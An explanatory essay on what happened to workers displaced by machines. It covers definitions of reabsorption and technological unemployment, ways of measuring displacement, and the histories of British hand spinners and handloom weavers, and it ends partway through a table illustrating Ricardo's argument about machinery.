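# What happened to workers displaced by machines and trade: evidence from the Industrial Revolution, the ice trade and globalisation

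## What it means for displaced workers to be reabsorbed

Worker displacement is the loss of a job or trade to a machine, a new product or imported goods. Economists have argued about it since the first textile machines, and historians have gathered evidence on what happened to displaced workers: hand spinners and handloom weavers in Britain, men who cut ice from lakes, telephone operators, and American factory workers who faced foreign competition after 2000. The central question is whether these workers were reabsorbed, meaning whether they returned to paid work and on what terms, and the answer depends heavily on how reabsorption is measured.

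In an invented town, 100 people weave cloth by hand until machines make their trade worthless. Within ten years a factory opens with 100 jobs. Young people from the surrounding farms take 70 of them and former weavers take 30. Someone who counts only jobs would find 100 before and 100 after, and might report a full recovery, even though 70 of the weavers never got one of the new jobs. Suppose that 20 of those 70 are still looking for work, 30 have given up looking and 20 have left town. Unemployment statistics normally include only people who are seeking work, so they would count only 20 of the 70.

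Total employment, the affected place and the displaced people can each recover without the others. If the factory opens fifty miles away, the country still has its 100 jobs, but the town has lost them and its shops have lost much of their business. If the factory opens in the town and nobody replaces the 70 young people who left the farms, the town has recovered, but the country has 70 fewer jobs than it began with.

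Workers are displaced when a machine, a new product or a wave of imports eliminates their job or trade or makes it much less valuable. This includes the many people who stay in a declining trade at falling pay and are never counted as unemployed. Displaced workers are fully reabsorbed only when they earn about what they would have earned without the shock, which is a stricter test than returning to their old wage. If a weaver earned 20 shillings a week before the machines and earns 20 again ten years later, while pay in similar trades has risen from 20 to 24, the weaver is still 4 shillings a week short.

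*What is Technological Unemployment?* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025), a history of the term, quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter's judgement of 1939 that the American economy of the 1920s had absorbed far more technological unemployment than it created. But Schumpeter added that for many workmen a loss of employment that looked temporary in the statistics was often permanent, and that a new job, when it came, might be "transitory, less skilled, or otherwise less desirable".

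Reabsorption also depends on age. Incumbents already work in a trade when the shock arrives and have years of skill to lose, while entrants start work afterwards and can avoid the trade altogether. A trade can therefore shrink with few dismissals, because the young stay away and the old retire. In 1935 the American labour economist Ewan Clague expected displacement to outpace reabsorption, and thought that in time "the surplus of older workers will be eliminated by age and death". Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) quote that forecast in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, but describe a happier change between generations in nineteenth-century Britain, where the children of displaced handloom weavers could work in cotton mills or train as engineers and telegraph operators. Neither process directly benefits older workers who lose their trade.

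Displacement can also harm later generations. In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) accept that new jobs have outnumbered lost ones over the last two centuries, but they note that some workers became unemployed or saw their skills lose value, and that disadvantages may have become fixed in particular regions and families. They argue for using historical evidence because researchers need decades of records to follow a worker's whole career, and more to follow the worker's children.

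### Technological unemployment

Technological unemployment is a loss of work that new technology causes and that other work available to the same people does not replace. Displacement is broader, since it includes a weaver who goes straight from the loom into an equally good job and so is not technologically unemployed. Küsters and Schneider similarly reserve the term "technological unemployment" for displacement "without immediate re-employment", and they ask economists to add words specifying its scale and duration. They call it aggregate when the overall unemployment rate rises, occupational when it affects the workers of one trade, and individual when it affects a single identifiable person. "Permanent aggregate" technological unemployment would be a lasting fall in the economy's total demand for labour.

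Under their definition, a temporary spell of occupational unemployment ends when the workers either find new jobs or leave the labour force. The spell is therefore over for the 30 weavers who gave up looking, even though they have not been reabsorbed.

Economists often use the term "technological unemployment" without defining it. Küsters and Schneider read 133 articles that use the term in twelve leading economics journals and found that 85 gave no definition. They also found that 95 did not indicate how long it lasts, and 67 did not indicate whether it affects an economy, a trade or a person. Of the articles that took a position on whether it could happen in theory, 97 accepted that it could and four denied it, but only 36 stated or implied that it had happened. The writers may have agreed less than these figures suggest, since they may have meant different things by the term. An economist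 who applies it to an occupation would count the weavers' town as a case of technological unemployment, while one who applies it to total employment would count the town as a counterexample.

Mokyr and colleagues argue that technological unemployment did not occur on a large scale in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. On the same pages, they report that real incomes fell for most domestic workers and independent artisans, and they describe "considerable distress". Both claims can be true, but the first is not evidence that the artisans fared well.

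Even with an agreed definition, the cause of job losses is hard to isolate. Vivarelli (2007) notes in *Innovation and Employment* that researchers have only rough measures of technological change, such as patents and research spending, and that employment also responds to the business cycle, labour regulation and trends in working hours. Workers may also lose their jobs because of an invention elsewhere without knowing it. Schumpeter wanted the term to cover cotton pickers who lost work because other fibres had taken cotton's market.

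### How an economy replaces lost work

Machines that destroy jobs also set off changes that create others. Karl Marx called this argument the compensation theory and doubted that these changes were sufficient. Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist who had worked in the cotton industry, gave an early version of it in 1803. He granted that machinery brought hardship at first but argued that cheaper goods and the work of making machines would eventually outweigh it.

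Economists have relied most on cheaper goods to explain how displaced workers are reabsorbed. A machine lowers costs, competition pushes prices down, and buyers buy more. Küsters and Schneider cite a 1940 article by the economist Hans Staehle that breaks this process into four rates: how far the machine cuts the labour needed, how far that cut lowers costs, how far lower costs lower prices, and how strongly demand responds. Any of these effects can be weak. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of the price of cloth and a machine halves the labour in each yard. Leaving aside the cost of the machine, the price can fall by 30 per cent, but sales would have to double to keep every weaver at work. If buyers spend the same total on cloth as before, they buy only about 43 per cent more of it, and the trade needs about 71 of every 100 weavers. Where a few firms dominate the market, the price may hardly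 fall at all.

Buyers who want no more cloth can spend what they save on other things, which creates work in other trades. This works only if they spend the money promptly, on goods that take labour to produce. Dismissed workers also stop spending, an objection that Vivarelli traces to Thomas Malthus, Simonde de Sismondi and John Stuart Mill. In the cloth example, if sales do not grow, buyers save 30 per cent of their old outlay, which is exactly what the dismissed half of the weavers used to earn. The buyers' new spending therefore has to create more work than the weavers' lost spending removes before it can make up for the lost weaving jobs.

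If competition is slow to bring prices down, the innovating firm makes extra profits, which it can invest in new production. *New Technologies and Employment* (Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, 2025), a survey of theory and evidence, gives two reasons this may fail to reabsorb displaced workers. Owners who expect bad times may delay investing, and a long enough delay can turn a temporary loss of jobs into a lasting one. Or they may invest in equipment that needs few workers. David Ricardo changed his mind about machines in 1821 because he also worried that funds would be diverted from wages to machinery.

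Building the machines also creates jobs, but this channel is the least able to compensate fully for the jobs lost because, as Marx explained, a machine is profitable only if making it takes less labour than it saves. Machine-makers also adopt labour-saving methods of their own. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz see no compensation at all when a firm buys the new machine simply to replace a worn-out one, which they consider the usual case.

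New products and new tasks are the most powerful source of replacement work. Even Marx conceded that new products create employment, but the amount varies greatly. In Vivarelli's view, the motor car created far more work than the home computer did. Some new products mainly replace old ones, as smartphones replaced cameras and music players. Displaced workers can take the new jobs only if they can learn the work and live within reach of it.

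Economists have also proposed lower wages as a remedy. As displaced workers compete for jobs, pay falls and employers find it worthwhile to use more labour again. In 1932 the American economist Alvin Hansen argued that sufficiently flexible wages would make technological unemployment impossible. The remedy fails if lower pay reduces spending and makes employers pessimistic, or if employers have no practical way to replace the machines with workers. Even if it worked, it would be a poor sort of reabsorption, because the pay cut is a large part of what the workers feared.

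Vivarelli tested these channels using data from Italy and the United States for 1960 to 1988 and found that falling prices did the most to limit job losses in both countries. Technological change was associated with higher overall employment in the United States, where innovation was more focused on new products, but the channels did not make up for the losses in Italy. Horst Feldmann's later study of 21 industrial countries from 1985 to 2009 found that innovation raised unemployment for a time but not in the long run. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz conclude that compensation is always at work but that nobody can assume full reabsorption in advance. All of this evidence concerns totals for whole economies, which could recover even if 70 of 100 weavers were still out of work.

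### Displacement and reinstatement effects

A more recent framework sorts the same forces by the tasks that people and machines perform. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the fall in demand for labour when machines take over people's tasks the displacement effect. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when new tasks appear that people do. Alongside these stands a productivity effect: cheaper production raises output, and with it the demand for labour in the tasks that people still perform. In simplified form:

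change in demand for labour = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker is therefore the worst case for labour, because it displaces as many people as a far more productive one but adds little to output. Using American industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before their article to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

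The expression measures the amount of work but doesn't show who does it. Leaving productivity aside, if 100 weaving jobs are lost and 100 factory jobs are created, the result is zero, whether former weavers hold all of the new jobs or none.

### How historians trace displaced workers

Historians need records of individuals to learn what became of the weavers themselves, but these are scarce for the earliest cases. The British census did not systematically preserve names nationwide until 1841, and the American census named only heads of household before 1850. For earlier decades, historians rely on parish surveys, in which clergymen, poor-law officers or visiting investigators listed local households, sometimes with each member's work and earnings. A good survey can include the paid work of wives and children, which census-takers often left out. But it describes one place at one moment, so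 it omits families who had already moved away in search of work.

For the period from the mid-nineteenth century onward, historians can use linked censuses. The researcher takes a man's name, age and birthplace from one census and searches the next, usually ten years later, for a man with the same name and birthplace who is ten years older. Computers now do this for millions of people. Clerks misspelled names, people misremembered their ages, and some names are very common, so the researcher must accept doubtful matches or discard them.

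False links between census records can make weavers seem to have changed trade more readily than they did. If 30 per cent of weavers really changed trade in a decade, but one link in five joins a weaver to a stranger and 95 per cent of those strangers are not weavers, the researcher will find that 43 per cent changed trade. Missing links also distort the results, because men who died, emigrated or changed their names drop out, and they may have fared very differently from those who stayed. Women who married between censuses usually changed their surnames, so many linked studies cover only men, which is a serious gap for trades that employed mainly young women. Because the censuses are ten years apart, a man who spent four years idle before finding work looks the same as one who changed jobs within days.

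Nineteenth-century censuses recorded occupations but generally not pay, so researchers estimate it with an occupational income score, which assigns each person the typical income of their occupation in a fixed year, often 1950 for the United States. A weaver's score changes if he becomes a labourer but not if he stays at the loom while his pay halves, so a researcher using the score misses that loss. The choice of year can also mislead. If the incomes date from after machines had lowered weavers' pay, weaving already has a low score, and a man who left it for poor work elsewhere may appear to have gained.

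To separate the effect of the machine from everything else that changed, economists use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a less exposed group from the change in an exposed one. If a weaver's pay stayed at 20 shillings while pay in similar trades rose from 20 to 24, the measured loss is (20 − 20) − (24 − 20) = −4 shillings. The method assumes that pay in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the machine. The estimate is misleading if the machine also affects the comparison group. If displaced weavers move into the similar trades and hold pay there to 22, the measured loss shrinks to 2 shillings, although the weavers are no better off and the workers already in those trades are worse off. Cheaper cloth benefits buyers in both groups, so that gain largely cancels out in the subtraction, and weighing gains against losses requires a separate calculation.

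## British hand spinners after 1770

Hand spinning, or making yarn on a spinning wheel, employed more people in eighteenth-century Britain than any other manufacturing job. Machines eliminated it between about 1770 and the 1830s. The job disappeared too early for linked censuses to track the spinners, so most of the evidence comes from written reports of the work women could find in particular places.

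### Spinning and the farming year

A cotton spinner stretched out a loose rope of fibre and twisted it by turning the wheel, then stopped to wind the finished length onto a spindle. The economic historian Joyce Burnette estimates that it took up to ten spinners to supply one handloom weaver with yarn, and since men did not spin, most textile workers were women.

*Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) describes how the hand-spinning trade worked. A yarn master delivered fibre to women and children in their homes, collected the yarn and paid by the amount spun. Spinners often stopped for the harvest and worked hardest in winter, when there was little farm work. They had no guaranteed hours and earned nothing if the master brought no fibre. The trade was strongest in textile centres such as East Anglia and the West Country, but it also reached remote uplands and farming villages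 where husbands and fathers did other work.

Hand spinning paid badly. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, use evidence from account books, spinning schools and poor-law records to find that wages did not rise much before the machines arrived, partly because isolated women often had only one powerful buyer for their labour. They also doubt that spinning fitted as easily around childcare as historians have assumed. Yet Craig Muldrew, the historian who first measured the trade's size, estimated that spinning often brought in more than a third of a poor family's income. Humphries and Schneider think his wage figures are too high, because several come from pamphlets by people with an interest in promoting particular kinds of cloth.

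Muldrew estimated that over a million women and children were spinning by 1750. Humphries and Schneider estimated in 2018 that spinning Britain's supply of fibre in 1750 would have required more than 500,000 full-time spinners. Many spinners worked only part-time, so the number of people who spun must have been larger.

Estimates of this kind divide the weight of fibre by the amount one person could spin, and historians disagree about that amount. For cotton, the economic historian Robert Allen assumes a pound a day, while Humphries and Schneider prefer 0.417 pounds. For the same supply of cotton, their rate implies 2.4 times as many spinners as Allen's.

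### From the jenny to the mule

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, invented in the mid-1760s, let one person work a row of spindles. Its sliding carriage stretched and twisted the threads as it moved out and wound them up as it moved back. Richard Arkwright's water frame, invented later that decade, stretched, twisted and wound the thread in one continuous motion. Samuel Crompton's mule, of about 1779, moved in and out like the jenny but could make coarse, medium or fine yarn.

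The first machines harmed hand spinners less than their spindle counts suggest. Maw, Solar and colleagues estimate in *After the great inventions* (2022) that a hand spinner made about eight hanks of cotton yarn a day (a hank is 840 yards), while a single spindle on any of the new machines made no more than two. A 16-spindle jenny only tripled a spinner's output. The early mule raised output per worker about fivefold and the water frame more than sixfold. By the 1790s, larger and faster machines had raised it to between nine and 18 times a hand spinner's output. By the early 1830s, a man with two mules and a few child assistants could make 1,788 hanks a day, nearly as much as a hand spinner made in a year.

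Displacement was correspondingly gradual. Cotton spinning was mechanised first because cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine, and wool and flax followed. In the early years some households used the new machines themselves. Arkwright estimated in 1784 that two-thirds of jennies were in workers' homes, although he was partly guessing. But men came to operate most of the mules and larger jennies.

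Workers smashed spinning machines in the 1770s. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire in 1780, but the government did nothing. A booklet published that year called for a tax on the machines. In 1794 another critic, whose complaint Fordham University reprints, wrote that 20 girls at wool-spinning machines did the work of 2,000 women and children. The critic was probably exaggerating, because this hundredfold gain is far larger than the one Maw and colleagues find for cotton in the same decade.

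The mills created jobs that in the 1790s paid about twice what hand spinning had paid over the century. But these jobs were few at first and clustered beside fast rivers in places like the Peak District, out of reach of a spinner in Suffolk. Mill owners wanted many women and children and few men, so a family that moved to a mill risked losing the husband's wage. Many owners took orphans from the parish instead. Cheap yarn also made more work for handloom weavers for a time, but most of those jobs were in the North and went to men.

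### What Schneider found

Historians of women's work had long written about the spinners' unemployment, but nobody had tried to measure it systematically. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* summarises an attempt to do so, a 2026 article by Benjamin Schneider in *Past & Present*. The article estimates that spinning employed about 8 per cent of Britain's population around 1770, or some 700,000 people, nearly all women and children. Schneider presents this as more cautious than Muldrew's research, which suggests perhaps 10 per cent for England alone. An earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), expressed the total as up to 20 per cent of women and children.

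There were no national unemployment statistics, so Schneider searched more than 200 written sources for statements about what work women could get. Three of these sources cover many places, including those by Arthur Young and Frederick Eden. Young, a writer on farming, toured England around 1770 and described what he saw and what his correspondents told him. In his account, women could find work almost everywhere, and he recorded spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. Eden's survey of the poor, published in 1797, covers fewer places, and only a handful had little or only seasonal work for women.

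The third source is a questionnaire that the Poor Law Commission sent to parishes before Parliament overhauled poor relief in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. A further 19 per cent, some of them already counted in the 34, described women's work as seasonal. Depending on the overlap, between about half and two-thirds of the parishes had some shortage of work for women, so the loss was widespread but not universal.

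Young and the commissioners did not cover all the same places, which could explain a difference between their results, so Schneider matched the parishes that appear in both. Around 1770 women had work in all of these parishes, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. More than 40 per cent of the parishes had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work. This is the best evidence in the study because it shows the change within the same communities.

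### From 8 per cent to under 1 per cent

Schneider also compares the jobs lost with the jobs that the machines directly created. In the 1851 census those factory jobs employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them. Women and girls in the new factories therefore made up less than 0.5 per cent of the population, against the 8 per cent who had once worked in spinning:

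8% − 0.5% = 7.5%

On this reckoning, a group equal to about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed some other kind of work.

Schneider's figure of 1 per cent may be slightly low. Maw and colleagues put the number of factory workers in cotton spinning in 1850 at about 185,000 for the whole United Kingdom, which then included Ireland. That is about 0.9 per cent of Britain's 21 million people, before adding anyone who spun wool or flax. But even if the true share were double Schneider's figure, most of the gap would remain.

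More seriously, the calculation compares two populations 80 years apart. A woman who was 20 in 1770 would have been 101 in 1851. The two percentages therefore don't show how many spinners moved to a mill, found farm work, went into service or stopped earning. The percentages may also measure different amounts of work, since a mill hand worked all year and many spinners did not.

Age also affects how to read the parish replies. A cotton spinner who lost her work at 20 in 1780 was 74 by 1834, so many of the women without work in the 1830s must have been the daughters and granddaughters of displaced spinners. Some had never worked as spinners themselves. Region by region, the replies describe work that had disappeared and not returned for the next generation, rather than lifelong unemployment among the original spinners.

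### Whether the machines were the cause

Sixty years separate Young's tours from the Poor Law questionnaire, and much else changed in the countryside in that time. Humphries and Schneider point out that arable farms also came to need less labour. The effects of losing farm work and losing spinning are hard to separate because each loss made the other worse. Women had spun when the farms did not need them, so a woman who lost harvest work in 1770 could have spent more time spinning. Where women still had farm work in summer but nothing in winter, the loss of spinning is the natural explanation for the lack of winter work. But in the 14 per cent of parishes with no work for women at all, farm work must have gone as well, so the machines cannot be the whole cause.

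In his survey, Eden found few places where women lacked work, although by 1797 machines had been spinning cotton for a generation. This fits Schneider's account if hand spinners of wool and flax still had work, as many did. But women's later loss of work could also have had causes that arose after 1797. To settle the matter, a before-and-after comparison would also need to include similar parishes that never had much spinning work.

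The authorities behind the questionnaire wanted to know why spending on poor relief had risen so steeply, so a parish officer with a large bill to explain had reason to stress the lack of work. Humphries and Schneider describe some of the replies as nostalgic. But the commissioners asked about work for women and children in general, and a number of respondents mentioned spinning unprompted, which makes it less likely that they were just giving the expected answer. The replies came from only about a tenth of the parishes in England and Wales, and the percentages give a hamlet the same weight as a town.

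Women may have found work that none of these sources recorded, which could make the loss smaller than it looks. In 1926 the economic historian J. H. Clapham claimed that other rural sidelines had replaced spinning, and that only some widows and others who had lived by it suffered severely. Schneider and Vipond object that he gave no evidence. Schneider accepts that some of the 7.5 per cent surely found jobs outside the textile factories, and women who had moved away for work would not appear in their old parish's reply. But unrecorded work would have to have been very common to reconcile Clapham's claim with reports from local people in hundreds of parishes that women had little or no work.

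Other scholars have argued that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure, not because they were pushed out. Wages offer a rough test of this. If women had been leaving spinning by choice, yarn masters should have had to pay more to keep them, but Burnette reports that hand-spinning wages fell. Humphries and Schneider add that families came to depend on a male breadwinner before men earned enough to support them, and that many needed parish relief as a result. A family that could afford to give up a wage would not usually have ended up on relief. Choice may better explain why women left paid work later in the century, when men's pay was higher. Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning helped to keep women's paid employment below its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, but so much else affected women's work over those 150 years that this is closer to conjecture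 than a finding.

### Mokyr's doubt and Schneider's answer

The spinners' experience challenges the view of Mokyr and colleagues, who doubt that the Industrial Revolution caused large-scale technological unemployment. In a summary of their article for the London School of Economics, they say the main lesson of the last two centuries is that living standards rose and predictions of disaster mostly proved wrong. Sceptics also point to the 1960s, when people voiced similar fears about automation but unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise.

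Schneider replies that economic historians found little unemployment among spinners because they had hardly looked for it. Few of these women had a formal occupation. They earned their living from several kinds of work, so losing one left many of them underemployed rather than visibly jobless, and their families absorbed the loss. In the debate over living standards in industrial Britain, historians noticed the problem mainly when it affected men. Max Hartwell, one of the optimists in that debate, conceded only "pockets of underemployment" in 1961.

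On the narrower question, Schneider has the better case. If about half the population worked, the 8 per cent who spun were roughly one worker in six. Losing an occupation that size, with work for women still short in many parishes 60 years later, is large-scale by any ordinary standard. In Küsters and Schneider's terms, this was occupational technological unemployment. It is still unclear whether it was also aggregate, meaning that total employment was lower for decades than it would otherwise have been, because nobody has a count of all the work that women did in 1770 or 1834.

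Schneider does not present the spinners as typical. Few trades have ever employed so large a share of a country's people, and by Schneider's estimate output per worker in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Maw and colleagues find a smaller increase when they also count the workers who prepared the cotton, from about 94 pounds of yarn a year for each full-time hand worker to 2,919 pounds for each factory worker in 1850. Even by that measure, buyers would have had to buy 31 times as much yarn to keep the same number of people employed.

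## British handloom weavers and the power loom

The machines that eliminated hand spinning at first created work for handloom weavers, who turned yarn into cloth in cottages and small workshops. Cotton weavers hardly existed as a separate group before the 1770s, but by 1820 there were about 240,000. Bythell's chapter *The labour force*, in a 1969 history of the trade, dates their effective disappearance to the late 1840s. Their pay collapsed long before their numbers did, and historians still disagree about how much of the fall in pay the power loom caused.

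### Boom and collapse

A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid the weaver by the piece. When machine-spun yarn became cheap in the 1780s, manufacturers needed many more weavers and bid up the rates. Plain weaving was easy to learn and required little money to start, so newcomers crowded in. In *William Radcliffe on the effects of technological change in the cotton industry*, an extract from an 1828 book, a cotton manufacturer recalls that his father turned to the loom after the family lost its estates because it was the "never-failing resource for subsistence" for men at the time. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older general history, reports that farmers could keep their labourers only by raising wages.

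*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) brings together the main figures for Britain. Most come from estimates that the statistician George Wood published in 1910, and the counts of power looms come from official reports and a history published in 1835. Earnings are in shillings (s) and pence (d), with 12 pence to the shilling, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | Power looms | Handloom weaver's weekly earnings |
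|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | – | 20s |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 56,000 | – | 6s 3d |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | at least 100,000 | – |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | – | – |

Estimates of the weavers' peak earnings vary. Cottontown, a local history site for Blackburn, gives 40 shillings a week for 1805, twice Wood's average for the following year. A parliamentary committee of 1835 gave nearly 27 shillings for the years 1797 to 1804. The committee also calculated how much food a week's earnings could buy, averaging the amounts of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat, and found that it fell from 281 pounds of food to 103 by 1818–25. Many of its witnesses were weavers petitioning for help, who had reason to exaggerate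 their hardship, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same collapse. Weekly figures may understate it, because weavers worked longer as pay rates fell. By the 1830s many were said to work 14 to 16 hours a day.

Estimates of the number of handloom weavers are also rough. The 1835 history gives a figure of 250,000 for 1834, when Wood's series was already falling towards 188,000. Wood estimated that 40,000 were still at work in 1850, by which time Bythell thought they had already effectively gone. In *The Last Shift*, Timmins (1993) considers the decline of handloom weaving in Lancashire alongside the finding that steam-powered machinery had reached only a few industries by mid-century.

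### How high pay encouraged the power loom

Handloom weavers' high pay may have helped to destroy their trade. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that high pay made even a poor machine worth using, because each hour of labour it saved was expensive.

The first power looms were very poor. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, had the idea in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on it without making a profit. William Horrocks of Stockport began work in 1795 and patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, his loom carried the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver managed 65. It could compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than handloom weavers. A new dressing machine also stiffened the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they reached the loom,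 which let one woman and an assistant run two looms.

Allen calculates the return on a mill with 100 looms at the prices of 1800 to 1814. To earn 15 per cent a year, each loom's shuttle had to cross 38 times a minute, close to what Horrocks achieved. Allen then repeats the calculation as if hand weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage. A standard piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and the shuttle would have needed to cross 64 times a minute to earn the same return. Inventors reached that speed only around 1820, after years of improving looms that were already in use. Allen concludes that the power loom might never have been invented without the weavers' high pay.

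Evidence from Ulster supports part of this argument. Linen manufacturers there could have bought power looms in the 1840s, since the cotton design needed only small changes, but hand weavers cost about a shilling a day and the manufacturers kept using hand looms. They began to switch in the 1850s, after the Famine had reduced the population and wages had risen. This is good evidence that pay affected when employers adopted the power loom, but weaker evidence that it affected the loom's invention. Cartwright spent heavily on developing the power loom in the late 1780s, when, by Allen's estimates, weavers earned about as much as labourers.

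Later looms were much faster, reaching about 76 crossings a minute after 1822, 100 by 1836 and 200 by 1860. Historians disagree about the size of the power loom's advantage. Acemoglu and Johnson repeat an estimate that by the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could weave up to 15 times as much as a cottage weaver. Allen's speeds imply closer to four times, even if the factory ran 78 hours a week and the cottage weaver worked 47.5.

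### Why the weavers' pay fell

The power loom came too late to be the main cause of the first collapse. Piece rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, were already falling at Bolton soon after 1800, when hardly any power looms were in use. By 1820 Wood's average had dropped by 59 per cent. If the 14,150 power looms of that year matched a good hand weaver's speed and ran for 78 hours a week, they did the work of about 23,000 weavers, a tenth of the handloom trade. Even that much cheap cloth can lower the price of similar cloth, so power looms probably had some effect. But *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's article, overstates this effect by attributing the collapse of 1800 to 1820 simply to the spread of the power loom.

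Easy entry to the trade probably did more to lower earnings. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of handloom weavers rose by 30 per cent while their earnings more than halved. Existing weavers wove more cloth to make up for lower rates, which added to the glut. *The Industrial Revolution* attributes most of the price-cutting to small masters with little capital. Irish migrants were among the newcomers, and contemporaries often blamed them for low pay, but Wood's totals do not separate them from other weavers, so the size of their effect is unknown.

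War and trade slumps explain the sudden drops. Near Colne, in east Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 27 in 1816, after peace had brought a slump and sent soldiers and sailors home to look for work. Earnings recovered a little, gradually fell to 19 shillings by 1825, then dropped to 12 in the slump of 1826.

The power loom best explains why pay never recovered. When a well-paid trade is easy to enter, newcomers can push its pay down to a labourer's wage, but they can't easily keep it far below that for decades, because people should stop joining the trade and start leaving it. In the 1820s a builder's helper earned about 27 pence a day, or 13s 6d for a six-day week, more than twice Wood's figure for a handloom weaver in 1830. By then power looms were multiplying, and each improvement to them lowered the price that hand weavers had to match.

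Low pay also slowed the spread of the power loom. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, hand weavers of cheap cloth were paid so little that employers saved hardly anything by switching to power. This is the reverse of Allen's argument that high wages encouraged mechanisation, and it helps to explain why the hand trade took more than 30 years to disappear after its pay had collapsed.

### Petitions and machine-breaking

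Weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage in 1808. Many employers supported them because they disliked being undercut, but Parliament refused. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and until 1824 the law banned workers from bargaining together. Acemoglu and Johnson believe that this lack of power helps to explain why workers gained so little from the new machines. The argument fits mill workers better than handloom weavers, because a minimum wage would have helped the weavers who kept their work but also given manufacturers a stronger reason to buy power looms.

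Some weavers attacked the machines instead. In 1812, during the Luddite machine-breaking, crowds attacked power-loom mills at Middleton and Westhoughton in Lancashire. In April 1826, weavers in east Lancashire smashed about a thousand power looms in four days. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* places that rising in the depression of 1825 to 1827, which hit cotton particularly hard. The destruction did little to stop the spread of power looms, and Britain had at least 100,000 of them in 1833.

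### What became of the weavers

Around half of the handloom jobs had gone by 1841, when linked censuses begin, so historians cannot follow most of the weavers from one job to the next. They have to work from totals and from what witnesses told official inquiries.

Between 1831 and 1850 the number of handloom weavers fell by 200,000, while the number of cotton factory workers rose by 144,000. Even if weavers had filled every new factory job, 56,000 would have needed work outside cotton. Mill owners staffed their power looms mainly with women and young people, including some of the weavers' own daughters.

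Death and retirement cannot account for the whole decline. If they had removed 4 per cent of weavers a year after 1831 and nobody new had joined, about 110,000 would still have been weaving in 1850, but Wood's estimate is 40,000. On that assumption, at least 70,000 people gave up weaving while they could still work, though the totals don't show whether they found a better job, a worse one or none.

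Many others kept weaving by hand for years at very low pay. The historian David Landes blamed their obstinacy in refusing to give up their independence for better-paid factory discipline. E. P. Thompson, whose history of the English working class appeared in the 1960s, was more sympathetic, noting that a family at home could talk, sing and choose its mealtimes, while a man who entered a mill felt that he had become a servant. But pride cannot have been the main obstacle before the mid-1820s, because there were almost no factory jobs for weavers to move to. Power-loom factories employed only 11,000 people in 1820. Cotton factory workers earned about a quarter more than handloom weavers that year, but a weaver of 50 had little chance of being hired, since employers preferred young workers who learned the machines quickly. Older men were therefore probably the most likely to remain.

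The weavers' children had the wider choice of work that Mokyr and colleagues describe, and a child's factory wage could allow a parent to keep weaving by hand. The census is a poor guide to how many families lived this way. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) matched children named in cotton-factory records to the 1851 census and found that it had missed a third of children's factory employment.

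Weavers' own pay fell even near the mills. Around Oldham, a spinning town, the wage for 63 hours at the handloom fell by two-thirds between 1814 and 1833, almost as much as family earnings fell near Colne. But in mill towns someone else in the household could find factory work, while weavers in more remote places had to move or wait for trade to improve. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, distress in the wool trade was worst in the West of England, and people were still leaving there for Yorkshire around 1840.

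Some families also topped up their earnings with poor relief, although no national figure shows how many. Officials offered little more than advice to help weavers find other work. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a commissioner who investigated the trade around 1840 and wrote that the weaver's best friends were those who would "advise and assist him to transfer his labour" elsewhere.

### Ricardo's argument about machinery

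David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he retracted this in a new chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he argued that a machine could keep its owner's profit intact while shrinking the fund from which workers were paid.

Ricardo distinguished gross produce, everything workers make in a year, from net produce, the part left for profit and rent after wages. Owners care about net produce, but employment depends on gross produce because wages come out of it.

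Ricardo imagined a capitalist who is both a farmer and a manufacturer of necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and a £13,000 stock of food and other necessities to support his workers. At a profit of 10 per cent on this £20,000, he makes £2,000 a year. One year he sets half his workers to building a machine.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
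| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine built | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit the owner consumes | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

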